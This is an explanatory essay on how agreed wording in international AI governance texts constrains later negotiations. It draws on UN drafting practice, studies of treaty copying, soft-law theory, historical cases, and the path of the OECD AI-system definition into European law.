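# How early agreed wording in AI governance texts constrains later negotiations

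## How diplomats reuse agreed wording

Agreed language is wording that states accepted in an earlier international text and that negotiators cite as a starting point or fallback when drafting a new one. Negotiators do this in most areas of diplomacy, from drug control to climate. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), many texts have appeared in a short time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies drew on them a month later. G7 documents, United Nations resolutions and declarations from a series of AI summits followed. Hardly any of these texts has legal force, yet drafters still reuse their phrases, and legislators have written some of those phrases into law.

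An early phrase can become a minimum for later rules, because no government wants to be seen retreating from it. It can also become a limit, because a government that disliked the phrase from the start refuses to go further. Or later negotiators may bypass it. The outcome depends a good deal on who is negotiating and what it takes to adopt a text in that forum.

### Who adopts the texts, and what force they have

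The OECD has about forty members, most of them wealthy. It adopts recommendations by consensus, without a vote, so any member can block a text by objecting. Countries outside the organisation may sign up to a recommendation afterwards. The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include China, India and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. It has no charter or permanent staff, and its leaders issue a declaration when all of them can accept the wording. The G7 is smaller, and its members are more alike: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. It never votes, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to decision-making for people who simulate UN debates.

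The UN General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. A resolution can pass by a simple majority of those voting yes or no, but a few subjects, including international peace and security, require two thirds. In practice, the Assembly adopts a draft without a vote unless a state asks for one. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, drafts treaties that countries outside Europe may also join. Its committee of ministers can adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds majority, though the drafters seek consensus first. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, has more than 120 parties. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, and by long practice they decide by consensus.

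Most of what these bodies have produced on AI is soft law: principles, declarations, codes and resolutions that states adopt without making them legally binding. Binding rules are treaties and legislation, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a manual from the UN training institute UNITAR, reprints a 1986 opinion in which the UN's lawyers set out which Assembly resolutions are binding. Resolutions on the organisation's budget and internal administration bind every member, however it voted. Nearly all others are recommendations, which do not legally bind even the states that voted for them.

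Soft law is easier to accept because it is not binding, but that acceptance can carry less weight in later negotiations. If a government accepts a phrase in a soft-law text and another government quotes it in treaty talks, the first can reply that it agreed only to a recommendation.

### From first draft to adoption

The UN General Assembly has the best-documented procedure of these bodies, which makes it possible to see where old wording enters at each step. Usually one state, the sponsor, writes the draft. If the draft follows up an earlier resolution, the rules in the UNITAR manual require the sponsor to start from that resolution's official text and show every change in Track Changes. Drafts that ignore this take longer to process. The UN's editors give delegations the same instruction, for the sake of speed and accuracy (United Nations, 2018). This probably affects bargaining more than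 the editors intend, because old sentences appear as clean print, while anyone who wants new wording has to mark it in colour and defend it.

The editors also check words that imply repetition. If a draft says the Assembly "reiterates" a point, they look for the earlier resolution that contains it. If they find none, they ask the sponsor to use another verb, such as "affirms" or "stresses".

When no earlier text exists, parties can argue at length over whose draft should open the talks, as Allan and Chasek describe in *Texts*, a chapter on studying environmental negotiations through their documents. Sometimes the parties ask the chair to write a "zero draft" so that no single state owns the starting text.

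Square brackets around a word, a paragraph or a whole document mean that at least one party objects to it. Going into the final round of the Paris climate talks in 2015, the draft of the agreement's central article contained six bracketed temperature goals, among them "below 2 °C", "well below 2 °C" and "below 1.5 °C". It also left open whether parties "shall" take urgent action or "agree to" take it. For the nature of countries' obligations, the negotiators typed "####", a placeholder for commitments, contributions, actions or plans. In UN General Assembly drafts, the brackets may name the objecting state. The General Assembly handbook of the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs illustrates the notation with an invented resolution on chocolate, in which the European Union and the G-77, a large group of developing countries, ask to delete the word "Swiss". Negotiators label a paragraph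 "agreed" when everyone accepts it, or "agreed ad ref" when delegates accept it but their capitals have yet to confirm.

When states cannot agree on new wording, they frequently fall back on agreed language, which the Swiss handbook defines as paragraphs, sentences or expressions from resolutions and decisions that the General Assembly has already adopted. According to the handbook, language from a resolution adopted by consensus carries more weight than language from one adopted by vote, and the Assembly's own language carries more weight than that of a smaller subsidiary body. By that reasoning, a phrase from the OECD or the G7 counts for less in the Assembly, where most of the states present had no part in writing it.

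CND Blog's *Committee of the Whole Friday morning* (2024), a live record of the UN's drug control commission, records one such case. Two proposals for one paragraph contradicted each other. Thailand's delegate suggested removing all the brackets and restoring the original. Russia asked for a few more minutes. Australia was content with the original, Russia then announced that it would "return to the originally agreed language", and the chair declared the paragraph settled. The delegates returned to the paragraph as it stood before the rival amendments, so negotiators can fall back on earlier wording within a single negotiation as well as between years.

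States sometimes fight over a phrase before it is adopted because it is hard to remove afterwards. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reported that in 2020 the United Kingdom wrote on behalf of India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States to object to the words "shared vision of a common future" in a UN declaration, which they associated with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The president of the General Assembly replaced the words with "the common future of present and coming generations", which sounds much the same to an outsider but did not give Beijing a phrase of its own to quote.

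After the last round of talks, the sponsor or chair often places the text under a silence procedure, in which it counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. The General Assembly used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to adopt decisions without meeting. The UN Secretariat's *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote* (2020) sets a minimum silence period of 72 hours and allows any member to request a vote during or after it. The procedure favours the existing text because a government with doubts must act openly to stop it.

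Formal adoption follows, by consensus or by vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no state objects, whereas in a unanimous vote every state present votes the same way. Rana (2007), in *Writing Skills & Resolution Drafting*, a training text by an Indian diplomat, notes that in most international conferences a country with strong objections lets the text pass and states its reservation afterwards. Where a vote is possible, blocking the text outright is risky. The United Nations guide explains that if a holdout forces a vote, the majority no longer needs the compromises it made to win everyone over and may withdraw them. Other delegations that had secured concessions then have their own reason to press the holdout to give way. In a body that never votes, that pressure disappears, and every member has something close to a veto.

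### Why old wording is hard to leave behind

The most obvious reason to reuse agreed wording is to save time. Many Assembly resolutions recur every year or every few years with only small changes, and a delegation that reopens one sentence invites others to do the same. Allan and Chasek observe that negotiators at climate and other environmental conferences commonly cite earlier decisions to avoid renegotiating the compromises in them.

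Negotiators can also defend old wording by pointing out that the other side accepted it last year and asking what has changed. The state that wants to move, in either direction, then has to explain why. In *Toward a Theory of Negotiation Precedent*, Crump (2016) calls precedent a source of power when negotiators make decisions. He finds that negotiation scholars have neglected the subject, and suggests studying it as a case of path dependence, in which an early choice makes later departures from it harder. He also points out that negotiators can set precedents deliberately. The United States seems to have intended something similar in March 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The non-binding text took three months to negotiate and had China and 121 other countries as co-sponsors, according to The News International's *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence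 resolution*. UN News (2024) reported that the American ambassador hoped the dialogue behind it would serve as a model for talks in other arenas, including the military use of AI.

A mandate, the text that tells a negotiating body what it may produce and by when, constrains more directly. In September 2024 UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Because the Compact had already established that the two bodies would exist, the negotiators who met in New York the following year had to settle only how they would work. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the resolution of August 2025 set out the terms for both and gave the panel forty members.

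A mandate held by one forum can also limit what negotiators agree in another. UN members negotiated the Sustainable Development Goals in 2013 and 2014, and the goal on climate change reads as weak. Allan and Chasek used drafts and meeting reports to explain why. They found that many countries did not want to prejudge the Paris climate talks then under way, so these countries added a footnote naming the UN climate convention as the primary forum.

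People outside the negotiations also build on the agreed wording. A legislature copies a definition into a statute, a standards body writes a test around it, and a company organises its compliance department to match. Each then has an interest in the definition staying the same, or at least in getting early notice of any change. This does not make the original text binding, but it makes the text harder to replace and creates lobbies for keeping it that did not exist when diplomats first chose the phrase.

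Some wording constrains very little, however often drafters repeat it. Rana lists conditions that dilute a commitment, such as "as feasible" and "to the extent possible", and a scale of timing words from "urgently" down to "eventually". Diplomats also write sentences that two sides can read differently, a device they call constructive ambiguity. States can carry such a sentence forward for decades without ever agreeing on what it requires. In its guidance, the United Nations promises to keep all six language versions identical while preserving "the desired level of vagueness".

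A draft that was nearly agreed gives negotiators nothing to cite later. Under Rule 16 of the UN climate convention, if parties cannot agree even on a procedural conclusion, the topic goes on the next meeting's agenda without the draft. Parties sometimes use the rule to get rid of proposals they dislike. Negotiators can fall back only on the last adopted text, which may be much older and weaker than the draft they nearly adopted.

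### An illustration with numbers

The following invented example isolates the role of the fallback, which is whatever remains in force or on record if the new negotiation fails.

Suppose three states are negotiating a text on AI whose strength can range from 0 (no commitment) to 10 (strict duties). State A wants 2, state B wants 5 and state C wants 8. Each state prefers the option closer to what it wants and does not object if two are equally close.

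At the start there is no earlier text, so if talks fail, the result is 0. State A wants a text of strength 2 and will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from 2 as 0 is. States B and C prefer any text on the scale to none, so consensus allows any text up to 4. Suppose B and C push A to its limit, and the three adopt a text of strength 4.

When the states meet again some years later, 4 stays in place if they fail to agree. State A would accept anything from 0 to 4. State B, which wants 5, would accept anything from 4 to 6. State C would accept 4 or more. Only 4 is acceptable to all three, so under consensus it stays, even though B and C want something stronger and A wants something weaker. If the forum decides by majority, B and C can outvote A and adopt anything between 4 and 6.

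Suppose A's government changes and its wish falls to 1. In the old forum nothing changes, because B and C refuse to go below 4. But if the talks move to a new forum that starts again from 0, such as a treaty conference where failure means no treaty, A will accept at most 2, so consensus cannot go above 2. A government that has become less keen on a commitment therefore has a reason to favour a change of forum.

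In the reverse case, A becomes more willing and its wish rises from 2 to 3. If talks started from 0, A would accept anything up to 6. With the old text in place, the text stays at 4, because A prefers 4 to anything higher, which would be further from its wish. The early agreement therefore keeps B and C from getting a text they would like better. The text begins to rise only when A's wish passes 4.

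| What failure leaves | Wishes of A, B and C | Rule | Texts that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 8 | Consensus | Up to 4 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 8 | Consensus | Only 4 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 8 | Majority | 4 to 6 |
| 0 (new forum) | 1, 5, 8 | Consensus | Up to 2 |
| 0 | 3, 5, 8 | Consensus | Up to 6 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 8 | Consensus | Only 4 |

In real negotiations, states also trade a concession in one paragraph for a gain in another, and they dislike being the last to object. They may disagree about whether a given sentence is a 3 or a 5. A new forum rarely starts quite from 0, because B and C will quote the old text. How much influence the old text has among states that may not have signed it, or that signed it only as a recommendation, is an empirical question.

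### Floors, ceilings and the evidence for them

Early wording acts as a floor when later texts keep at least what it promised. It acts as a ceiling when some parties try to go further but later texts do not. If no party wanted to go further, the wording was not a ceiling, because it held no one back. One phrase can be both a floor and a ceiling, as the text of strength 4 was under consensus, and many phrases are neither.

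Applying the tests means comparing the early and late texts on four points. One is whom the text addresses. A sentence about what "all actors" ought to do places a weaker demand on any government than one that names governments. In the operative paragraphs of its resolutions, the General Assembly may "request" action from the Secretary-General, but it usually only "invites", "urges" or "encourages" member states.

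The choice of verb also matters. "Shall" carries the strongest legal obligation, while "should" and "encourage" set out expectations. In 2001 the Assembly reiterated that "takes note of" signals neither approval nor disapproval, so a resolution that takes note of an earlier set of principles has not adopted them.

Scope means the systems and activities the words apply to, along with any exceptions, and headlines can be misleading about it. Allan and Chasek recall that campaigners called a 2019 decision under the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste, a "ban" on plastic. The decision only required the importing country's prior consent for trade in some plastics.

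Definitions are the last of the four, and a small change in their wording can hide a long dispute. The parties to the UN treaty on desertification used the term "zero net land degradation" in 2012 and "land degradation neutrality" by 2015.

The four can move in different directions. A treaty may change "should" to "shall" while covering fewer systems or exempting national security. The early text would then be a floor for the verb but not for the scope, and a single verdict on the whole text would hide that difference.

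Even a perfect match on all four points proves little by itself, because states that wanted the same thing in 2019 and 2024 would write similar texts in both years without relying on agreed language. In the illustration, three states that all wanted 4 would adopt 4 twice, leaving the same record as the three deadlocked states. Allan and Chasek raise the same difficulty about campaign groups, which claim victory when their phrases appear in a final text, although some governments may have independently favoured similar wording. Scholars who measure copying between treaties also face this problem, because overlap shows where words came from but not whether they constrained anyone.

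Successive drafts can show that a state proposed weaker or stronger wording and that the old phrase came back. If a delegation tried to delete a commitment and failed, the commitment had some constraining effect. If no draft ever contained an alternative, shared preference is the simpler explanation. Statements at adoption are the next best evidence, because states use them to record what they disliked. The Assembly adopted the August 2025 resolution on the AI panel and dialogue by consensus (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*), but UN Press reported that several delegations, including Iraq for the G-77 and China, still explained their positions. Such statements are only partial evidence, because governments make them for audiences at home and the Assembly's rules bar a resolution's sponsors from explaining a vote on their own text.

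Failed amendments give the clearest evidence of how earlier wording limits later texts. In the Assembly, a state may put an amendment to a vote before the vote on the draft itself, and a recorded vote shows which states wanted to go further or less far. The defeat of an amendment that would have strengthened an old phrase is close to direct evidence that the phrase set a ceiling, although the majority may have rejected the amendment on its merits and cited the old phrase as a polite excuse.

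Many negotiating drafts never become public, and researchers generally get only the first and last versions. Delegates circulate the drafts in between by email or on an internal network to protect sensitive proposals, and drafts posted online tend to disappear after the meeting. Many bargains are made in what UN diplomats call "informal informals", gatherings with no record and no interpretation. The negotiators of the Sustainable Development Goals were unusual in leaving a 182-page compilation of everyone's proposals, but even that captured only one moment in months of talks. In *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard (2025) argue that the diplomatic record is so scattered and poorly versioned that it is hard to reconstruct how particular phrases travelled or who made the first move. They want international bodies to publish dated drafts within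 six to twelve months of the end of talks.

Ceilings are hardest to prove in bodies that work by consensus, which is also where they are most likely by the arithmetic of the illustration. When states vote, an attempt to go beyond the old wording can leave a numbered document and a vote count. In a consensus body, a delegation that sees its proposal will fail usually withdraws it in private, and the published text shows only that the old phrase survived.

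## What happened to early wording in other fields

Trade agreements are the best place to measure how much old text survives in new treaties, because governments have signed hundreds of them on similar subjects and published most of the texts. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig, 2015) opens with Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru, whose annexes on government procurement contain a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at around the same time and signed an agreement with it a week later, so someone had apparently copied text from the wrong agreement.

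### How much negotiators copy

Allee and Elsig compared 211 two-party trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. After removing the opening and closing sentences and most annexes, they used software to find every run of five or more words that an agreement shared with each earlier one, across 22,351 pairs. In the median agreement, 69 percent of the text came from a single earlier one. The mean was lower, at 58 percent, because a minority of agreements contained very little copied text. Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova matched on 99 percent of their text. When Allee and Elsig counted only whole matching sentences, the average overlap fell by only ten points.

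Their published article uses a larger sample of several hundred agreements. At least a hundred of them take 80 percent or more of their contents from one earlier treaty, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*

Countries mostly copy their own earlier agreements. In nearly all pairs of agreements with an overlap of 85 percent or more, one party had signed both. The 2015 draft does not establish whether the common party imposed its text, the first agreement set a precedent, or both sides wanted to save work. The published abstract points to governments with little capacity that rely on existing templates and powerful states that want to spread their preferred rules.

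The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States and eleven other countries signed in 2016, shows how much influence a large state's template can have. *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016) compared it with 74 earlier agreements and found that the ten most similar were all US agreements. Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2015) calculated that 82 percent of the investment chapter's text was copied from the agreement between the United States and Colombia. The United States withdrew in January 2017, but the other eleven countries suspended only about twenty provisions and kept the rest. American wording therefore governs trade among those countries, even though the United States is not a party to their agreement.

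Figures for whole treaties mix routine customs procedure with politically sensitive clauses. In *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal isolated the clauses on labour rights and the environment, which have more in common with AI principles. Although the treaties are binding, drafters usually write these clauses in loose terms such as "shall strive to ensure". Of the 348 agreements in the sample, adopted between 1989 and 2009, 135 had labour clauses and 107 had environmental ones.

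The three researchers listed every five-word sequence in each clause and counted how often it occurred. If A_i and B_i are the counts of sequence i in two clauses, their measure of likeness is the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ(A_i × B_i) / (√ΣA_i² × √ΣB_i²)

The score is 0 when two clauses share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Suppose each clause contains twenty sequences, each occurring once, and thirteen of them appear in both. The numerator is then 13, the denominator is √20 × √20 = 20, and the score is 0.65. Labour clauses in American agreements with Jordan and with Central America differ by only a few words and also score 0.65. Peacock and her colleagues treated any pair scoring 0.5 or more as sharing boilerplate, meaning standard text that drafters reuse.

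By this test, about 5 percent of all possible pairs of labour clauses shared boilerplate, as did about 1 percent of environmental pairs. The shared wording formed separate clusters around the European Union, the United States and the European Free Trade Association. For labour clauses, the odds of a match were about 80 percent lower when two agreements had no member in common, and they fell by roughly a fifth for each year between the two signatures. Having rich members on both sides made no reliable difference. Peacock and colleagues concluded that states reuse these clauses mainly to save effort, and that power matters little.

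That seems to conflict with Allee and Elsig's finding that powerful states spread their rules. Both findings may be right, as Peacock and colleagues suggest, because Allee and Elsig's concerns whole treaties and the other concerns soft clauses that nobody expects to enforce. A powerful state has little reason to use its influence on a promise to "strive". In both accounts, governments carry wording from one negotiation to the next, and the same few governments sit in the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

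### Citing old texts in the Security Council

Negotiators can also invoke an earlier text without repeating its words. The UN Security Council now does this routinely. Ridi and Gasbarri (2023), in *The Role of Previous Resolutions in the Practice of the Security Council*, found 21,274 references to earlier resolutions in the 2,489 resolutions the Council had adopted up to 2019. The average resolution contained 8.5 references in 2005 and 27.5 in 2017, though resolutions also grew longer.

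Ridi and Gasbarri compared 2,124 resolutions with their official drafts to find out whether states care about these references. In 28.25 percent of cases, the references changed before adoption. Ridi and Gasbarri argue that nobody would reopen a circulated draft over something that did not matter. The figure probably overstates how much states care, because it includes references that were only reordered, and late edits to Council drafts are often technical corrections.

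In 2002 the United States wanted UN Security Council Resolution 1441 to recall a 1990 resolution that had authorised states to use "all necessary means" after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Much of the argument over the draft concerned this request, according to press reports at the time. The final text included the reference, and the United States treated the 1990 resolution as a legal basis for its 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some members who voted for the 1990 wording would have rejected this use of it.

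Security Council negotiators do go back to earlier texts, but mostly to recent ones. Between 2015 and 2019, the average age of a cited resolution was four years. About a third of the resolutions in the collection (805) were never cited by later ones, and only ten were cited more than a hundred times. The most cited is Resolution 1325, on women, peace and security, from 2000. Frequently cited resolutions tend to be general in theme, and a broad range of states had usually sponsored them. Length was a very poor predictor of how often a resolution was cited.

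### What settled wording gains and costs

In *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements*, the international lawyer Waibel explains why states might reuse wording and why they might regret it. Reuse saves time, which should matter most to a state in a hurry, such as the United Kingdom when it had to replace the EU's trade and aviation agreements after Brexit. Old wording may also reflect the experience of earlier drafters. Paul Cravath, a New York lawyer, wrote in 1916 that only a courageous man would strike out a provision because he could not at that moment see its use.

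Familiar clauses also make legal outcomes more predictable, but only if courts or arbitrators have interpreted them. Arbitrators often rule on investment treaties, but people rarely litigate non-binding declarations. AI principles therefore gain less predictability from familiar wording than treaty clauses do.

Weak states may also gain some protection, because a small government facing a large one can point to a text that a neutral body wrote, such as the UN's model tax treaty, instead of starting from nothing. But a large government can do the same by presenting its own template as the normal way of doing things, or by signing with an easy partner first and citing that agreement to the others. Waibel gives the example of the United States, which put wide intellectual property protections into a 1990 treaty with Poland while talks on global rules were under way.

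International tax treaties show how much trouble settled wording can cause later. Their basic design dates from work at the League of Nations in the 1920s. Under a standard clause, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, called a permanent establishment. An online company can earn large sums in a country without one. France's 3 percent tax on digital services conflicted with this clause. Because the clause appears in many treaties, changing it in one leaves it in place in the others.

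Waibel argues that states keep such clauses partly because, once wording is standard, other governments ask what a state that omits it intends to do. He also doubts how much consent means when officials sign text they never examined. The argument is plausible, but the paper proposes eleven hypotheses that Waibel has yet to test. The evidence on one of them is already mixed, since Peacock and colleagues did not find the power effects that he thinks possible.

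### A step towards binding rules, or a rival to them

Kenneth Abbott, a legal scholar, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, gave the standard account of how soft wording can become law. They use "soft" to mean more than non-binding. In their account, an agreement is hard when it binds its parties, states its rules precisely and gives a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret them. An agreement that is weaker in any of these ways is softer, so a binding treaty full of vague promises is also soft.

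Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, quote the view that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable on its own terms. On this view, a principle may serve its purpose without ever becoming a treaty. Soft agreements are easier to negotiate and limit sovereignty less. They also let governments learn before they commit, and some governments will promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement.

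Shaffer and Pollack accept that this happens, mainly where powerful states agree, but they object that scholars had looked only at cases in which soft and hard rules support each other. They argue that where powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs, each takes the issue to the forum that suits it and promotes new wording there to undermine the old. They also argue that negotiators in a soft forum bargain harder once they know that someone will use its wording elsewhere, and that binding rules become less certain when a rival text offers another reading.

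One example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, had written voluntary standards for decades. The World Trade Organization's 1995 rules gave those standards weight in trade disputes. That same year, the Commission voted 33 to 29 to approve residue limits for growth hormones in beef, which the Europeans opposed. The Commission had previously worked mostly by consensus, but its decisions could now help a country win or lose a trade case.

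The 2015 Paris climate agreement revived the argument in another form, because each government writes its own pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it. In *The Paris Approach to Global Governance* (2015), the American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that public pledges which governments keep revising suit climate change better than a rigid treaty would. The political scientist David Victor had argued similarly in a 1998 chapter on trade in dangerous chemicals, saying that years of running a voluntary scheme had taught governments what the scheme required before they bound themselves to it.

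Rachel Brewster's *Stepping Stone or Stumbling Block* (2010) disputes the assumption that a weak first step leads to stronger rules. Brewster, a law professor, was writing about American climate legislation, but her reasoning also applies to soft international texts. A modest first measure can satisfy many of the people who demanded action, and it gains defenders among the businesses and officials who have adapted to it. Supporters of a stronger agreement then have less pressure to work with. Whether she is right in a given case depends largely on whether demand for stronger rules survives the first text.

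### Four histories

**Nuclear accidents.** In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear activity, issued voluntary guidelines on which accidents governments should report to other countries and what information they should give. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The Soviet government announced it two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Government experts drew on the guidelines when they met in Vienna that summer. On 26 September the agency's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

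The treaty made notification a duty, but only for accidents whose release could be "of radiological safety significance for another State", and the country where the accident happens makes that judgement first. Under a separate article, states "may" notify others of accidents involving nuclear weapons.

**Chemical exports.** The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued guidelines on chemicals in 1987. Both texts at first relied mainly on the exchange of information. In 1989 the two bodies added prior informed consent, under which an importing government says whether it will accept a listed chemical and exporting countries respect the answer. The voluntary scheme ran for most of a decade before governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, which entered into force in 2004.

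The convention took over the voluntary procedure and an initial list of 27 chemicals. Under its saving clause, parties may still give stronger protection than the treaty requires, so the procedure served as a minimum. The list is harder to extend, because adding a chemical requires consensus. Since 2006 a handful of countries have repeatedly used that rule to keep out chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos.

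The OECD adopted its guidelines on privacy and cross-border flows of personal data in September 1980. Two of their eight principles are that organisations should collect data for a stated purpose and be accountable for following the rules. The text calls the guidelines "minimum standards" that countries may supplement. It also asks countries not to obstruct data flows in the name of privacy more than protection requires, so its drafters intended both to set a minimum level of protection and to limit trade barriers.

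The OECD guidelines never became a treaty, and their influence is harder to trace than in the other cases. The Council of Europe was drafting a binding convention on data protection at the same time, which it opened for signature in January 1981. Both groups of drafters drew on national laws and reports from the 1970s. When the European Union passed its data protection directive in 1995, the preamble credited the Council of Europe's convention and not the OECD. The guidelines' influence is clearest in Australia, whose Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD recommendation in its preamble, and in New Zealand, whose 1993 act names it in its long title. The United States, which had also backed the guidelines, still had no general federal privacy law for business when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018.

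European law kept the OECD's minimum protections. The General Data Protection Regulation turned the OECD's statement that a data controller "should be accountable" into a duty to comply and to prove it. The OECD's limit on trade barriers had less effect. The EU's 1995 data protection directive restricted transfers to countries outside the EU whose protection was not "adequate", and Europeans decided what counted as adequate.

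In July 1990 the G7 leaders called for a forest convention by 1992. Malaysia, India and other developing countries opposed it because they saw it as an attempt to control how they used their own land. The Rio conference in June 1992 instead produced a text whose title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles". It affirms each state's sovereign right to use its forests according to its own development needs.

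Governments continued their talks through a panel from 1995, a forum from 1997 and the UN Forum on Forests from 2000. The resolution founding the UN Forum asked it to consider a legal framework within five years. In December 2007 the General Assembly adopted a "non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests". Its title still included the qualifier "non-legally binding" from 1992. European governments tried to negotiate their own treaty under a 2011 mandate, but the talks ended in 2013 without agreement.

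### Why forests differ, and what four cases can prove

The 1992 wording meets the test for a ceiling because some governments tried to go beyond it and failed. But the wording may not have caused that failure. The states that opposed a treaty did so before the principles existed, and the text reflected their success in blocking one. Brewster's mechanism may have contributed later, since each new forum gave governments a way to appear active, but the opposition would probably have been enough to prevent a treaty without it.

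Shaffer and Pollack's account fits better. A duty to report accidents puts little burden on a country until one happens, and any country may be downwind of an accident. Importing countries wanted the chemicals procedure, and exporters could accept a request for consent more easily than a ban. Companies that moved data between countries preferred those countries to have similar laws. A forest treaty would have put most of its costs on countries with large tropical forests for the benefit of everyone else, and the richer countries did not offer enough money to change that. The early texts in the other three fields were also first attempts at rules that most participants could accept, whereas the Forest Principles were what remained after an attempt at a treaty had failed.

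These four cases cannot show how often soft wording becomes binding. All four are well known, three of them because they led to law, and the sample leaves out the many texts that have been forgotten. The Security Council figures suggest how many of those there could be. The three texts also led to law in different ways, since two became treaties with similar contents, while the privacy principles spread through national statutes alongside a rival treaty. The cases do refute the claims that soft wording always leads to binding rules or always prevents them.

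A comparison within the nuclear field is more informative than the contrast with forests, because both cases involved the same agency and the same accident. The IAEA had been writing voluntary safety codes for reactors since the 1970s, so detailed wording on reactor safety was also available in 1986. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. Its preamble commits them to general safety principles "rather than" detailed standards, and the codes stayed voluntary. Binding codes could have forced governments to rebuild or close working power stations, whereas the notification treaty only required them to report accidents.

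## The OECD definition of an AI system in European law

Governments accept a definition more easily than a duty to report accidents or rebuild reactors, because a definition requires nothing until another clause attaches a duty to it. The OECD's definition of an "AI system" moved from a non-binding recommendation into two binding European texts in about five years. One is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which places duties on companies according to how risky their AI systems are. The other is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024.

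The definition first appeared in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), alongside five principles for trustworthy AI. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for human-defined objectives and with varying levels of autonomy. In *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (2024), a history of the definition in EU lawmaking, Trincado Castán points out that the OECD avoided describing the systems as intelligent, probably because there is no agreed definition of intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, noted in 2020 that the definition would be hard to apply without examples of what is and is not AI.

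### How the wording passed between Paris and Brussels

The definition of an AI system changed at every stage of the EU's lawmaking process. The European Commission proposes a law. The member governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, and the elected European Parliament each amend the proposal. The three institutions then settle a common text in closed talks called trilogues.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 copied the OECD's phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". But it defined AI as software built with techniques listed in an annex, including statistical approaches and optimisation methods that much ordinary software uses. The governments' text of November 2022 deleted the annex and named machine learning and approaches based on logic or encoded knowledge in the definition itself. It also introduced the verb "infers" and no longer required humans to define the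 objectives.

Parliament removed the techniques and returned to the OECD's "machine-based system". But its draft of 3 March 2023, quoted in Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament’s Position on the EU’s AI Act*, replaced the OECD's "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit" and "real" with "physical".

Several political groups and industry bodies had asked Parliament to return to the OECD definition, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. Parliament explained its decision to do so in June 2023, when it added a paragraph to the bill stating that the definition should follow the work of international organisations to ensure "legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance".

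The OECD was by then revising its own text. Its digital policy committee approved a new definition on 16 October 2023, and its governing Council adopted it on 8 November. All the versions begin with a "machine-based system".

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
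| Operation | Makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |
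| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | As OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As OECD 2023 |

The OECD published a reason for each change. It dropped "human-defined" because a system's objectives may be implicit. ChatGPT's developers, for example, do not program its objectives directly, and the model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. The phrase "infers, from the input it receives" draws attention to the rules and data a system works on, whether people or machines supply them. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the recommendation covers systems that generate text, images or video, although it considers content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation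 or decision. It replaced "real" because virtual environments are real too. It mentioned adaptiveness because some systems, such as voice recognition, keep changing after release.

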